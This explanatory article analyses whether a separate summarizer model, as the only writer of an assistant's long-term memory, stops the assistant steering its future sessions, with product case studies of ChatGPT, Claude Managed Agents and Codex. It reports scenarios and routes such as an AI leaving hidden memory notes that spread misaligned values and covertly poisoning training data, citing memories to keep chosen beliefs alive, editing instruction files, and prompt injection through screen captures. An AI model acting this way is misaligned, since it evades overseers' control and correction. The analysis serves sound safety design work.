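# Separate summarizer models as the only writers of an AI assistant's long-term memory

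## How an assistant gets a memory, and why the writer matters

AI assistants such as chatbots and coding agents run on large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce the text that should follow it. An assistant with long-term memory can use in one conversation what came up in an earlier one. Some assistants write that memory themselves. In other systems, a second model call, the summarizer, condenses the record of past conversations into notes, and the model that talks to the user (the acting assistant, or "the assistant" for short) cannot edit them directly. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a model's behaviour in one conversation can affect what the same model reads from memory in later ones.

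### One cycle of memory

A language model keeps nothing between conversations. Its knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which developers normally freeze before release. Anything else it uses must be in its context window, the limited span of text it can take in at once, and each new conversation starts with that window empty. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory systems, call this "inherent statelessness" and define an agent's memory as an external store alongside the frozen weights. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares such a model to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but can't learn anything new. That person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn the subtleties of the job, which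 is why Herd expects developers to add memory whatever the risks.

The usual remedy is to save some text and show it to the model again. A session is one continuous conversation or task run, from an empty context to its end. It produces a transcript, a full record of the user's messages, the assistant's messages, and any calls the assistant made to outside tools (such as a web search) and their results. A writing step turns some or all of the transcript into notes, which go into the memory store, the saved text or records that software adds to later sessions or searches during them. When the user returns, the software puts the notes into the prompt, and the model reads them like any other text. The model doesn't remember the events they describe, and it can't check the notes unless the system also lets it search old transcripts.

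One line of notation covers the writing step:

M' = S(M, U, A)

M is the memory store before the update, U the user's turns in the transcript, A the assistant's turns, and S the summarizer. The updated store is M' = S(M, U, A). Tool results can go with U, since the assistant asks for them but does not write them. After a second session the store becomes S(M', U', A'). Because the assistant read M' before it wrote A', its words from the first session now reach the store through both M' and A'. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, expresses nearly the same thing in two equations. In the first, the agent's action depends on what it reads from memory, and in the second, the new memory depends on the old memory, the input, the action and the feedback. Since actions and memory affect each other, a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

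Suppose a user plans a trip over two sessions. In the first, she tells the assistant that she wants to spend a week in Portugal in May, has 1,500 euros, is vegetarian, and can't choose between Lisbon and Porto. The assistant compares the two and recommends Porto. She says this sounds good and that she will ask her sister, who is coming along. Two weeks later, she opens a new session and asks the assistant to find them somewhere to stay. Without a memory store, the model has no record of who is travelling or which country they are going to.

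Suppose first that the assistant has a tool for saving notes. Before the first session ends, it saves the note "User is going to Porto in May with her sister. Vegetarian. Budget 1,500 euros." The note is useful but wrong on one point, because the assistant had only recommended Porto and she had not decided. In the second session, the assistant reads the note, assumes she has chosen Porto, and lists guesthouses there. This can happen without any intent to mislead. But the assistant chose every word that the second session started from, and it could have written something else, such as that she prefers the assistant to book things without asking.

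Suppose instead that the assistant has no memory tool, and a second model reads the transcript after the session and writes: "Planning a week in Portugal in May with her sister. Budget 1,500 euros. Vegetarian. Undecided between Lisbon and Porto; the assistant recommended Porto." In the second session, the assistant asks whether the sister has agreed. A more careless summarizer might have written "leaning towards Porto" or left out the sister. The assistant doesn't choose the words in either case, but it does affect them. If it had argued for Lisbon instead of Porto, M' would have been different, even with the same user and the same old memory. If it had ended the session with a recap such as "so, Porto, in May, for two", the summarizer could have copied that sentence.

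In this notation, a self-written note is the special case in which S only copies a marked piece of A into M. A separate summarizer reads its input instead of copying from it, and that input still includes A.

### The training episode and the myopic assistant

Who chose the words in a memory should matter because of how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring process gives the result a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A training episode is the stretch of behaviour whose results the process scores together, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot.

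*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which analyzes whether training might produce models that perform well only to gain power later, distinguishes two senses of "episode". Often the word just means whatever natural-seeming unit designers have decided to call an episode. Carlsmith prefers the "incentivized episode", the span of time over which training itself pressures the model to optimize. If training ran from January to July 2023, no weight update can have responded to anything an action caused after July, so the incentivized episode lasted at most six months and may have been far shorter. Developers who want to know how far ahead training has pushed a model to look need to know the incentivized episode, and they can't determine it just from what they have called an episode.

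A small game shows how the two can differ. Once a day, an agent chooses between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. Taking always earns exactly 1 point more that day than giving, whatever happened the day before. Over many days, though, an agent that always gives collects about 10 points a day, while one that always takes collects 1. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a game like this with learners that were supposed to consider only the present reward. Ordinary learning algorithms settled on taking, but Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, sometimes learned to give. *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith's forum version of the passage, reprints results for five Q-learning agents, two of which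 gave almost 90% of the time. Adding an outer process that replaces the worst-performing learners with copies of the best could also lead to giving. Krueger and colleagues call short-sightedness "non-trivial to implement", and these results support that.

That short-sightedness is called myopia. The prospect of a result changes what a myopic assistant does only if the result falls within the current episode. Krueger and colleagues observe that a myopic learner has no incentive to alter its own future inputs, because doing so could improve only its future performance. Scoring short episodes doesn't guarantee myopia. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes and ends up with the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, which might earn just as much reward. One reader of the forum version objected that the incentivized episode is a confused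 notion, and that the longer-term pressure its definition rules out might in practice be merely rare.

With ordinary chat, developers have some grounds for treating each session as one episode. Reward comes at the end, the environment resets, and nothing the model does in one conversation has an obvious way of affecting the next. Cross-session memory removes the third ground and most of the second, because saved notes carry over into later conversations. Like the giving move in the game, saving a note takes a little effort today for a benefit tomorrow. Self-written memory therefore creates two problems for anyone who wants an assistant to care only about the current conversation. The assistant can influence its own later inputs, and scoring each session separately gives it no reason to write good notes. A developer who wants good notes must either have a grader judge them immediately or count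 the results of later sessions towards the score, and the second option lengthens the episode.

In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (2025) describes how an AI's values might spread through its memory. In its scenario, an AI dislikes some aspect of how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. This usually hardly matters, because the AI is fairly myopic about it and limits itself to small gestures within the task at hand. Occasionally, though, an instance writes a striking note about it in a memory bank that humans can't read, so that later instances will be more inclined to act. Over a long deployment, the rare disposition becomes common, and perhaps strong enough that the AI covertly poisons the training data for the next model. Redwood Research argues that values aimed at long-term influence are especially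 likely to spread, because they lead an instance to write such notes. Tests before release would tend to miss the process, because it is impractical for auditors to reproduce a memory with such a long history. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says that nobody has seen a clear example.

Herd's version of the worry doesn't depend on any intent to influence anyone. An agent might store the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or some AIs. Its commitment to being helpful and harmless to people would stay the same, but from then on it would apply quite differently. Herd sees no neat way to separate that kind of learning from the kind that makes an agent good at its job.

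Redwood Research's remedies include making the system more stateless by using several independent memory banks, running some instances without memory, and periodically deleting what is stored. These measures make the system less useful. Using a separate summarizer sacrifices less usefulness because it keeps the memory but stops the assistant from writing to it. A different model call reads the transcript and writes the notes, and this summarizer is the only writer if the assistant has no other way to add to the store. The assistant can then no longer leave its successor a message in words of its own choosing. If training also scores the assistant only on the current session, the hope is that it will have neither the means nor a reason to influence what it will read next.

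This argument is open to some obvious objections. The assistant's turns are still an input to the summarizer S, and whether that influence counts as control depends on the definition of control. The summarizer may also be the same trained network under different instructions. Its developers may have rewarded it for the success of later sessions, which would reintroduce the longer horizon through the summarizer.

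### Two early designs

The separate summarizer is older than the safety argument for it. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) wanted chatbots that could hold a conversation over days, at a time when leading dialogue models could take in only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They paid crowdworkers to play characters who chat over as many as five sessions, with imagined breaks of a few hours or days, and to summarize the important points after each session. They trained a summarizer on those summaries to record anything new and pertinent in the latest turn of dialogue, or to store nothing if there was nothing to add. A separate generator reads the stored lines and produces the reply.

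Their reasons for summarizing were that raw history is long and that the generator has to sort through all of it. In conversations with crowdworkers, the summarizing systems scored between 3.62 and 3.68 out of 5 for engagingness, against 3.47 for a model given as much raw history as would fit and 3.14 for BlenderBot, the existing system they started from. The model still predicted the next human message better with the best human-written notes than with the trained summarizer's. The notes covered both speakers, and dropping either speaker's half made these predictions worse, so the memory was more useful when it included what the model's own side had said.

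*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the language model manage its own memory. It borrows the idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. One block of the prompt holds key facts about the user and the persona the assistant is playing, and only the model can change it, through function calls. When the context window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning so that the model can choose important information to save. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of old messages and incorporates them into a running summary. *MemGPT* describes memory edits and retrieval as "entirely self-directed", which is true of the facts block but less true of the running summary, because the software decides when to make it.

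GPT-4 with MemGPT answered 92.5% of questions about earlier conversations correctly, compared with 32.1% for GPT-4 with only a lossy summary of the past five sessions. MemGPT could also search the complete message history, which the baseline could not, so the result doesn't show that self-written memory works better than summaries. The gap may be due more to keeping the transcripts than to which model wrote the memory.

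Du calls the question of who decides what to store, retrieve and discard perhaps the most consequential and least discussed dimension of memory design. Du sorts the answers into fixed rules, a model prompted to manage its own memory (MemGPT is the standard example), and a model trained to do so. A summarizer that runs after every session fits none of these neatly, because a fixed rule determines when it writes and a model other than the acting assistant determines what it writes. Some current products have this kind of summarizer, alongside any memory functions they give the assistant itself.

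The value of this arrangement depends partly on whether an assistant that can't write its own memory can still determine what it will read later, especially when the summarizer has the same weights or was trained toward the same goal. It also depends on how faithful the summaries are, meaning how much of what the assistant wrote they keep, in what form, and attributed to whom.

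## What counts as the only writer, tested on current systems

Products that use a summarizer often leave the acting assistant other ways to change what later sessions read. The safety argument for a separate summarizer applies only to systems without these other ways, so the definition of "only writer" needs to exclude any system that has them.

### A strict definition

The formula M' = S(M, U, A) describes a system in which the assistant can reach the memory store only through its turns in the transcript. Real products need a few more letters. Let E stand for entries that the assistant writes itself, such as saved notes. Let C stand for the software's record of which memories the assistant has used, and F for any other saved text that the next session loads, such as a file of instructions in a software project. The update becomes

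M' = S(M, U, A, E, C)

and the next session starts from M' and F together. (In some products E goes straight into the store without passing through S, which is worse for the argument.) The summarizer is the only writer if the system has no E and no C, and if the assistant can't edit F.

The usage record C is the least obvious of these because the assistant adds no words through it. But if the software drops unused memories, the assistant affects which ones survive, and deleting a sentence changes the store as much as adding one. F matters because a developer might lock the folder called "memory" while the next session also loads a notes file that the assistant can edit, so the assistant could still leave its successor a message.

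Software permissions have to enforce the summarizer's role as the only writer. A prompt telling the assistant not to edit its memory works only if the assistant complies, and a separate writer is meant to avoid relying on that. The permissions also have to apply during sessions, because an assistant that can edit the notes afterwards can undo the summarizer's work.

The definition lets the user write to the store, because people should be able to correct what a product has recorded about them. It also lets the assistant influence the store through A, and a summarizer that shares the assistant's weights could still meet the definition.

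### ChatGPT

At first, ChatGPT wrote its own memories. From April 2024, it could add to a list of "saved memories" during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a coming trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that curates memories from past chats without waiting for a request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a rebuilt version, which had begun to reach paying users in the United States by early June 2026.

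Dreaming draws on many conversations at once to maintain one overall picture of the user, which it also revises as time passes. In OpenAI's example, an entry about going to Singapore in July changes after the trip to say that the user went there. The date can trigger that edit without any new message.

Users can change the store through a memory summary page. They can review, add, update and delete entries, and choose which topics ChatGPT should raise and when, according to *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, a developer's blog post (Vaughan, 2026). But the page shows a summary of the memories, so users may be checking a condensed version of what later sessions draw on.

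It is less clear whether the assistant can still write to the store directly. OpenAI lists three generations of the feature, with saved memories in 2024, saved memories plus dreaming in 2025, and dreaming alone in 2026, and says dreaming had never before been sufficient on its own. This suggests that the background process now handles memory alone, but it doesn't establish that the assistant has lost its older tool for saving memories. If ChatGPT still saves a memory when a user asks, it doesn't meet the strict definition.

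OpenAI's announcement describes the writer only as a background process. It doesn't name the model behind it, give a schedule, or explain whether the process reads the assistant's replies or just the user's messages. An outsider would need all of these details to judge the arrangement. For example, if dreaming reads only the user's messages, the assistant can influence memory only through what it gets the user to type.

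### Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service from Anthropic for companies that build agents on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the service's memory store is a set of files that agents edit with the same command-line and code-execution tools they use for other work, so in ordinary use these agents write their own memory.

Over many sessions, the agents' small edits leave duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a clean-up job for this, still in research preview. A dream takes one existing store and between 1 and 100 transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest values, adds insights from the transcripts, and writes the result to a new store. The old store stays unchanged, so a developer can review the new one and delete it if it's worse.

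The developer starts each dream, which takes from minutes to a few hours, and picks the model that runs it. The current choices are ten Claude models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5.2, so the dreaming model can be the agent's own or a different Claude model. The developer can also add instructions, such as to focus on coding style or to keep certain content unchanged. Anthropic warns that an instruction to change a particular sentence generally has no effect, because the job synthesizes its inputs instead of editing the text line by line.

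Dreaming alone doesn't make the summarizer the only writer. The new store starts as a copy of the old one, including whatever agents wrote there. Later sessions can attach it in place of the old store or alongside it, and agents can then write to it. But Anthropic lets developers give agents different permissions on the same store, and an agent with read-only access can't change it.

A developer could therefore meet the strict definition. They would start with a store that no agent has written to and attach it read-only to every session. After some sessions, they would run a dream over the transcripts and replace the old store with the dream's output, also attached read-only. The agent would also need to have no other store it can write to and no other way to leave files for its next session. Among products whose memory settings are public in this much detail, this is the only one whose settings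 seem to make the strict definition achievable.

Anthropic suggests, as an example, that a store shared by a whole organisation might be read-only while each user's store allows writes, so a separate summarizer would not be the only writer of personal memory. An audit log records which agent and session each memory came from, which should at least let a developer tell an agent's entries from a dream's.

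Developers also have a commercial reason to let agents write. In Anthropic's post, Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors and 27% lower cost. These are a customer's figures in the vendor's marketing, with no stated baseline. They don't compare notes from agents with notes from a dream, so they don't show how much developers would lose by making the store read-only for agents.

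### Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's computer and keeps its transcripts and memory files there. Because those files are local and OpenAI publishes the source code, outsiders can see much more of how its memory works than they can with ChatGPT. The memory feature is off until the user enables it, and OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland at launch.

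Codex writes memory in two stages, according to OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the developer notes that accompany the code. When the user starts a new session, Codex looks in the background for earlier transcripts that have been idle for at least six hours and are no more than 30 days old, the defaults in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. It sends each transcript in a separate call to an extraction model, which writes a detailed memory and a short recap. Codex then redacts secrets and saves both.

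The extraction model receives an edited transcript. *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, an unofficial Chinese walk-through that quotes the source code, explains that Codex first removes the developer's instructions and the text of project instruction files, so that the model doesn't mistake them for the user's preferences. If the remaining text is too long, Codex cuts the middle until it fits into 70% of the model's input window. This is likely to keep an assistant's closing account of its own work, but may remove a mistake and its correction from halfway through. Codex prompts the model to ignore any instructions inside the transcript and to ask itself, "Will a future agent plausibly act better because of what I write here?" If the answer is no, the model should return nothing.

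A consolidation agent then merges these extracts with the existing memory files. Its instructions forbid it to open the transcripts, so it also lacks anything the extraction model left out. It writes a searchable handbook, a short summary that Codex puts into the prompt of later sessions, and reusable "skills", which can include scripts for later sessions to run. Codex gives this agent no network access, lets it write only locally, and switches off its memory and collaboration features. Those limits should make it harder for the agent to leak data or start further agents, but they don't restrict what the assistant can put into the transcripts from which the extracts are made.

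It is hard to establish which models do this work. The *Configuration Reference* lists an optional override for each stage but names no default. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the guide to an add-on that builds memories from screen captures, says that if users don't set a memory model, Codex uses their default model. If so, the summarizer and the assistant would normally have the same weights.

Other accounts point to fixed defaults that OpenAI updates over time. *Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026) named gpt-5.3-codex as the consolidation model in April, and *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) named gpt-5.4-mini as the extraction model in May. Aident AI's *Codex Memory Uses Models You Did Not Choose?* relays an August 5, 2026 bug report from someone who ran Codex with another company's model. That person's logs showed background requests for two OpenAI models they had not selected, gpt-5.6-luna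 for extraction and gpt-5.6-terra for consolidation, and the report traced both to the code for unset defaults.

Aident AI sells tools for agents and is reporting someone else's findings. Still, logged requests are better evidence of what the software did than one sentence in a help page, and they fit the pattern in the blog posts. Most likely, a user who keeps the default settings gets summarizers that OpenAI picked, which may or may not match the model they are talking to. A user can remove this uncertainty by setting both overrides.

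Codex fails the strict definition whichever models it uses, because the assistant has a direct way to add to the store. The prompt that introduces memory to the assistant, as the Chinese walk-through quotes it, allows updates only when the user directly asks for one. The assistant must then save a small file in a notes folder and leave the main memory files alone. The consolidation agent must treat every such note as authoritative and merge it, but must never carry it out as an instruction. What the assistant writes in a note therefore reaches later sessions after a delay.

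The limits on these notes are instructions in a prompt. Codex also has a sandbox that can restrict which files the assistant can write to, but users can switch it to full access, and then presumably only the prompt would protect the main files.

The notes folder seems to have replaced an even more direct way for the assistant to change its memory. *Agent IDE*, an adapted copy of Codex, preserves a February 2026 change to the prompt that governs how the assistant reads memory. The change pushed the assistant to correct the handbook in the same turn when it found a stored detail out of date. The stated reason was that correcting only the answer would leave the stale fact in the store. Requested notes give the assistant less freedom than that, but corrections are slower.

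### Retention by use

In Codex, the assistant also influences which memories last. Its prompt requires it to end a reply by citing any memory files it used. For each extract behind the citation, Codex adds one to the usage count and resets the date of last use. Before the next consolidation, Codex sets aside extracts that have gone unused for more than 30 days, counting from the day of writing if they have never been used. It ranks the rest by usage count, then by how recent they are, and passes on at most the top 256. Users can change both limits.

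Suppose a programmer has two sessions in the same week. In one she mentions that she dislikes a certain testing library. In the other the assistant concludes that her test suite is unreliable. The summarizers write an extract for each session. Over the next month the assistant cites the extract about the test suite several times and never cites the one about the library. After 30 days Codex stops passing on the extract about the library. The consolidation agent is instructed to delete text supported only by removed extracts, so the user's preference disappears from the handbook unless it also came up in another session. The assistant's conclusion stays, and one citation every 30 days keeps it eligible as long as the store has room.

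The limit of 256 extracts matters only to heavy users, since each extract covers one session. Codex ranks extracts by number of citations before recency, so one with three citations from last week comes ahead of one with a single citation from yesterday, and new extracts without citations come behind both. If 256 or more cited extracts were still eligible, Codex would leave a new one out of the files, and the assistant could not cite it.

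The strict definition excludes systems that rank memories by how often the assistant reports using them. The assistant can't write new text this way, but it can help existing text survive or leave it to expire, so a model that wanted to preserve a particular belief could cite it whenever it had an excuse. Nobody appears to have shown a model doing this. The ranking can also favor some memories without any intent by the model, because the assistant can only cite memories it has in front of it. There are still good reasons to rank memories by use, since use is a fair sign that a memory is useful, and a store that never forgets memories fills up with useless ones.

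### Other assistants

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the assistant write to its own memory. According to Anthropic, every conversation starts by loading CLAUDE.md files, in which users write standing instructions, and "auto memory", notes that Claude itself writes from the user's corrections and preferences.

A design from Letta, the company that grew out of the MemGPT project, comes closer to the strict definition. A "sleep-time" agent revises memory in the background, and the main agent reportedly has no tool for editing core memory, the block of text that stays in its prompt. That would reverse MemGPT's original arrangement. Under the strict definition, the main agent also can't write to any archive that later sessions can search, so an agent without the core-memory tool would still not qualify if it could add to such an archive.

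The same question applies to ChatGPT and to the memory feature in the Claude app, Anthropic's consumer product. If the assistant in the Claude app can enter an edit when a user asks for one, it has the same kind of route into memory that the notes in Codex provide.

The table covers the products whose makers document their memory in some detail.

| System | What the summarizer reads | Which model it is | When it runs | What else can change what later sessions read | Only writer? |
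|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat history from many conversations | Undisclosed | In the background, on an undisclosed schedule | User edits; possibly saved memories | Unclear |
| Claude Managed Agents | One store and 1 to 100 transcripts | A Claude model of the developer's choice | When the developer starts a dream | Agents with write access; the developer | Only if the developer attaches every store read-only and leaves the agent no other persistent files |
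| Codex | Extraction: one edited transcript per call. Consolidation: the extracts and existing memory files | Configurable; accounts of the defaults conflict | In the background once a new session starts | The assistant's notes and citations; project files; screen captures; user edits | No |
| Claude Code | No separate summarizer for auto memory | The assistant itself | The assistant writes as it goes | Project files; user edits | No |

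### Routes outside the memory feature

For coding agents, the widest route around the summarizers may lie outside the memory feature. Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, which holds instructions for whichever coding agent works on the project next. In *Memories*, the user guide to the Codex feature, OpenAI advises teams to use AGENTS.md for rules that must always apply, and to treat memories as a helpful layer of recall. The file is therefore meant to take priority over anything the summarizers produce, yet the agent can edit it like any other file in the project. Codex removes the file's text from the transcript before the extraction model sees it, but loads the file directly into the next session.

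A developer can close this route for known files. Anthropic notes that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context and may not follow it, and it recommends hooks, small programs that run before a tool call, for blocking an action whatever the model decides. A hook that refused edits to instruction files would enforce the restriction instead of relying on the model to follow it. But the agent could still write a code comment, a to-do list or a README that the next session might read. A coding agent has to write files, so it can satisfy the strict definition only for the files its developers think to protect.

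Chronicle, the Codex add-on, gives text another route into memory. It is an opt-in preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Macs, and it periodically starts a short Codex session that summarizes recent screen captures into memories. The summarizer's input can therefore include anything on the screen, such as a web page, somebody else's document, or a report that the assistant itself wrote an hour earlier. This text lacks the labels that a transcript would give it, so the summarizer has to guess who wrote it. OpenAI warns that Chronicle increases the risk of prompt injection, in which a web page contains malicious instructions for the model.

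Web searches and outside tools raise a milder version of the problem. Codex can exclude sessions that used them from memory generation, but this setting is off by default. A stranger's web page can therefore contribute to a memory, and the assistant usually decides which pages to open.

The assistant's route to memory through the user is the hardest to close. In ChatGPT, the assistant could write a line and suggest that the user add it to the memory summary page. In Codex, it could end a task by asking whether it should remember something for next time. A "yes" might count as the direct request that the prompt requires, even though the assistant supplied both the idea and the wording. Most such suggestions would be useful, and many users would welcome them, but no permission setting can separate the useful ones from the rest, because the user is supposed to have write access.

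## What it means for an assistant to control its future inputs

If a system meets the strict definition, the assistant can affect the memory store only through its turns in the transcript. Even then, it has influence over its later inputs if its output changes them. It has control if it can choose the change, and it has an incentive if its training rewards choosing the change.

### Influence, control and incentive

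An assistant can influence its future inputs by accident. For example, it might tend to end its travel advice with a reminder to buy insurance. A summarizer could then record that the user is interested in travel insurance, and the assistant would bring it up in later sessions. The assistant's habit changed its long-term memory, but if it had no idea how the summarizer would treat the reminder, it couldn't have chosen that entry or avoided it.

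An assistant with a tool for saving notes can control its future inputs. It can write "going to Porto" or "undecided" and know what the next session will read. Researchers sometimes measure this kind of control as empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines empowerment as the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and the observation that follows. Mutual information is how much one quantity reveals about another, and the maximum covers every way the agent could choose its actions. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, the measure concerns only how the agent could affect the world, so an agent that never uses its options can still have high empowerment.

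An agent can also be wrong about how much control it has. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the environment responds, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs about those responses. An assistant that wrongly believes the summarizer reads only the user's messages has more control than it thinks. The assistant could discover its mistake from published source code, its training data, or having the same weights as the summarizer.

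An assistant can control its future inputs without having an incentive to do so. If training scores it only on the current session, a notes tool gives it control over later sessions but no reward for using that control. Standing to benefit from a change isn't enough to create an incentive either. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess program that would gain if its opponent resigned immediately but has no way to make that happen. An earlier definition counted this as an incentive, which Carey and colleagues say overstates the incentives that shape what an agent does.

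*Instrumental Choices* (2026) separated permission from incentive in an experiment that measured how often language model agents showed instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour that serves as a means to a further end. When the rules allowed such behaviour, agents showed it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it didn't. Blocking the honest way to complete the task had a larger effect, raising the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Most runs still showed no such behaviour, so an incentive makes it more likely but not certain.

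### A test for incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for finding incentives from the structure of a system. The method represents the system as a causal influence diagram, a graph without loops whose arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and the rest for other relevant variables.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. One arrow runs from the choice of posts to clicks, because people click on what they see. Another runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to clicks. The system can therefore earn more reward by choosing posts that suit the user, which is all the designers want, or by changing the user's opinions so that their clicks are easier to predict.

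To find out whether the agent has a reason to use the user's opinions in this way, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive. Take an agent that already follows the best policy for its reward, and let X be the variable in question. Then imagine that X takes the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision d, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some such change makes a difference to expected reward:

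E[R with X as under d] ≠ E[R]

Both sides are conditional on what the agent knew when it decided. (Everitt and colleagues write U for reward, but here U already stands for the user's turns.) The graph gives a quicker check, since an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward.

The same test works for memory. The assistant's turns in the first session, A, have an arrow to that session's reward, R, and another to the updated store, M', because the summarizer reads them. M' has an arrow to the assistant's turns in the second session, A', which have an arrow to that session's reward, R'. This makes a path from A through M' to R', but it leads to something training rewards only if training counts R' as well as R.

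Suppose the user who can't choose between Lisbon and Porto comes back for a second session. If the summary records that she is leaning towards Porto, the assistant can list guesthouses straight away, and the session's expected score is 0.8. If the summary records that she is undecided, the assistant has to start with a question, and the expected score is 0.6. Suppose also that the assistant can get the first summary by pushing Porto and the second by comparing the cities evenly, and that this choice doesn't affect the first session's score. When training adds up the two sessions' scores, the best policy is to push Porto. Replacing the resulting summary with the one an even comparison would have produced lowers the expected total by 0.2, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the store. When training counts only the first session, the replacement doesn't change the score,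 so the assistant has no such incentive, although it has the same influence over the store.

The path only makes an incentive possible. If both summaries led to a score of 0.7, training on both sessions would not favour either. Everitt and colleagues also note that their criteria can't compare the strength of incentives and require the designer to know the causal relationships. Their results cover a single decision, so applying them to several sessions means treating the assistant's later behaviour as fixed. The test applies to an agent that is optimal for the reward in the diagram. Training on short episodes could still produce a model with goals beyond the episode, as in Carlsmith's example of the gold coins, and the diagram would not show those goals.

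A developer can also overlook an arrow from later events to the reward for the first session. There may be one if, for example, the developer trains the summarizer on how well the next session goes and the assistant also receives that training.

### Path-specific objectives

Scoring only the current session removes the assistant's incentive to influence its memory, but it does so by ignoring everything that happens later. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective method. The agent still learns from the consequences of its actions, but training leaves out any effect on reward that passes through one chosen part of the world. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs.

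In their simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to earn the 10 points. The experimenters then train an agent on a path-specific objective, which calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing now gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

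The agent can still respond to the person's actual position. If one of its occasional random actions knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path because that path is open. In general, the calculation compares an action with a default action and fixes the delicate part at the value it would have had under the default.

For a memory system, the delicate part would be M'. Suppose the assistant also books a flat for the user during the first session, and this makes the second session go better. A path-specific objective could reward the assistant for the booking while calculating the second session's score with the summary that some default behaviour would have produced. In the Porto example, that might be the "undecided" summary, so the expected score would stay at 0.6 whether or not the assistant pushes Porto, and it would have no reason to push. The assistant would also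 get no credit for ending the session with an accurate recap, which matters less if the summarizer works well.

The default summary is hard to work out. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding it at its current value. For memory, holding it fixed would mean scoring the second session with the old store M, which is easy but leaves out everything the user said in the first session. Simulating a trustworthy assistant would be closer to the idea, but would require guessing how the user would have answered it. Path-specific effects that last for more than one step can't in general be determined by experiment alone, so the method depends on simulations or further assumptions.

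Removing a system's incentive to change something delicate, such as users' preferences, may not keep it from changing for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommendation service built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully harming accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves learners between environments so that they don't receive the results of their own changes, slowed the drift at first but later led to more of it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

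Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part stable if actions that don't aim to change it are unlikely to harm it. They say stability is hard to prove. A memory store should be less stable because each session starts from notes that earlier sessions helped produce. Even an assistant with no incentive to influence its memory could fill the store with its own habits, such as reminding users about travel insurance.

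### The argument for a separate writer

The simple case for using a summarizer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An assistant that writes its own memory steers later sessions, because it chooses text that they start from.
2. In the new design, a second model writes the memory.
3. Therefore, the assistant no longer steers later sessions.

Writing an assistant's memory is a way to steer the assistant. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) treats an agent's policy as depending on both the model and its prompt, and counts memories as part of the prompt. Changing the memories therefore changes the policy even if the weights stay the same. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative", because a system may later treat something from a passing exchange as established knowledge. In any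 system that meets the strict definition, a second model writes the memory.

An assistant can influence its future inputs even if a separate summarizer is the only writer of its memory. In the formula M' = S(M, U, A), the summarizer S would have to ignore the assistant's turns A to prevent this, and in practice summarizers usually read them. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, is typical. At the end of each session, it gives a language model the user's inputs, the assistant's responses and the tool results to summarize. The assistant can therefore affect the summary through what it says, much as a politician who can't edit a newspaper can affect an article by choosing what to tell the reporter.

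A defender of the design could make the narrower claim that session-only scoring leaves the assistant no incentive to use its indirect influence. This is more plausible, but such scoring would also remove that incentive for an assistant that writes its own notes. A separate summarizer makes session-only scoring practical, because the developer no longer has to reward the assistant for later sessions to get good notes.

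### What the separation removes

When a separate summarizer writes the memory, the assistant can no longer choose the exact wording. With a notes tool, it could save a precisely phrased instruction or an odd string of characters that would mean something only to another copy of the model. A summarizer that paraphrases will probably break both, although it may copy a quotable sentence verbatim. How often that happens has to be measured.

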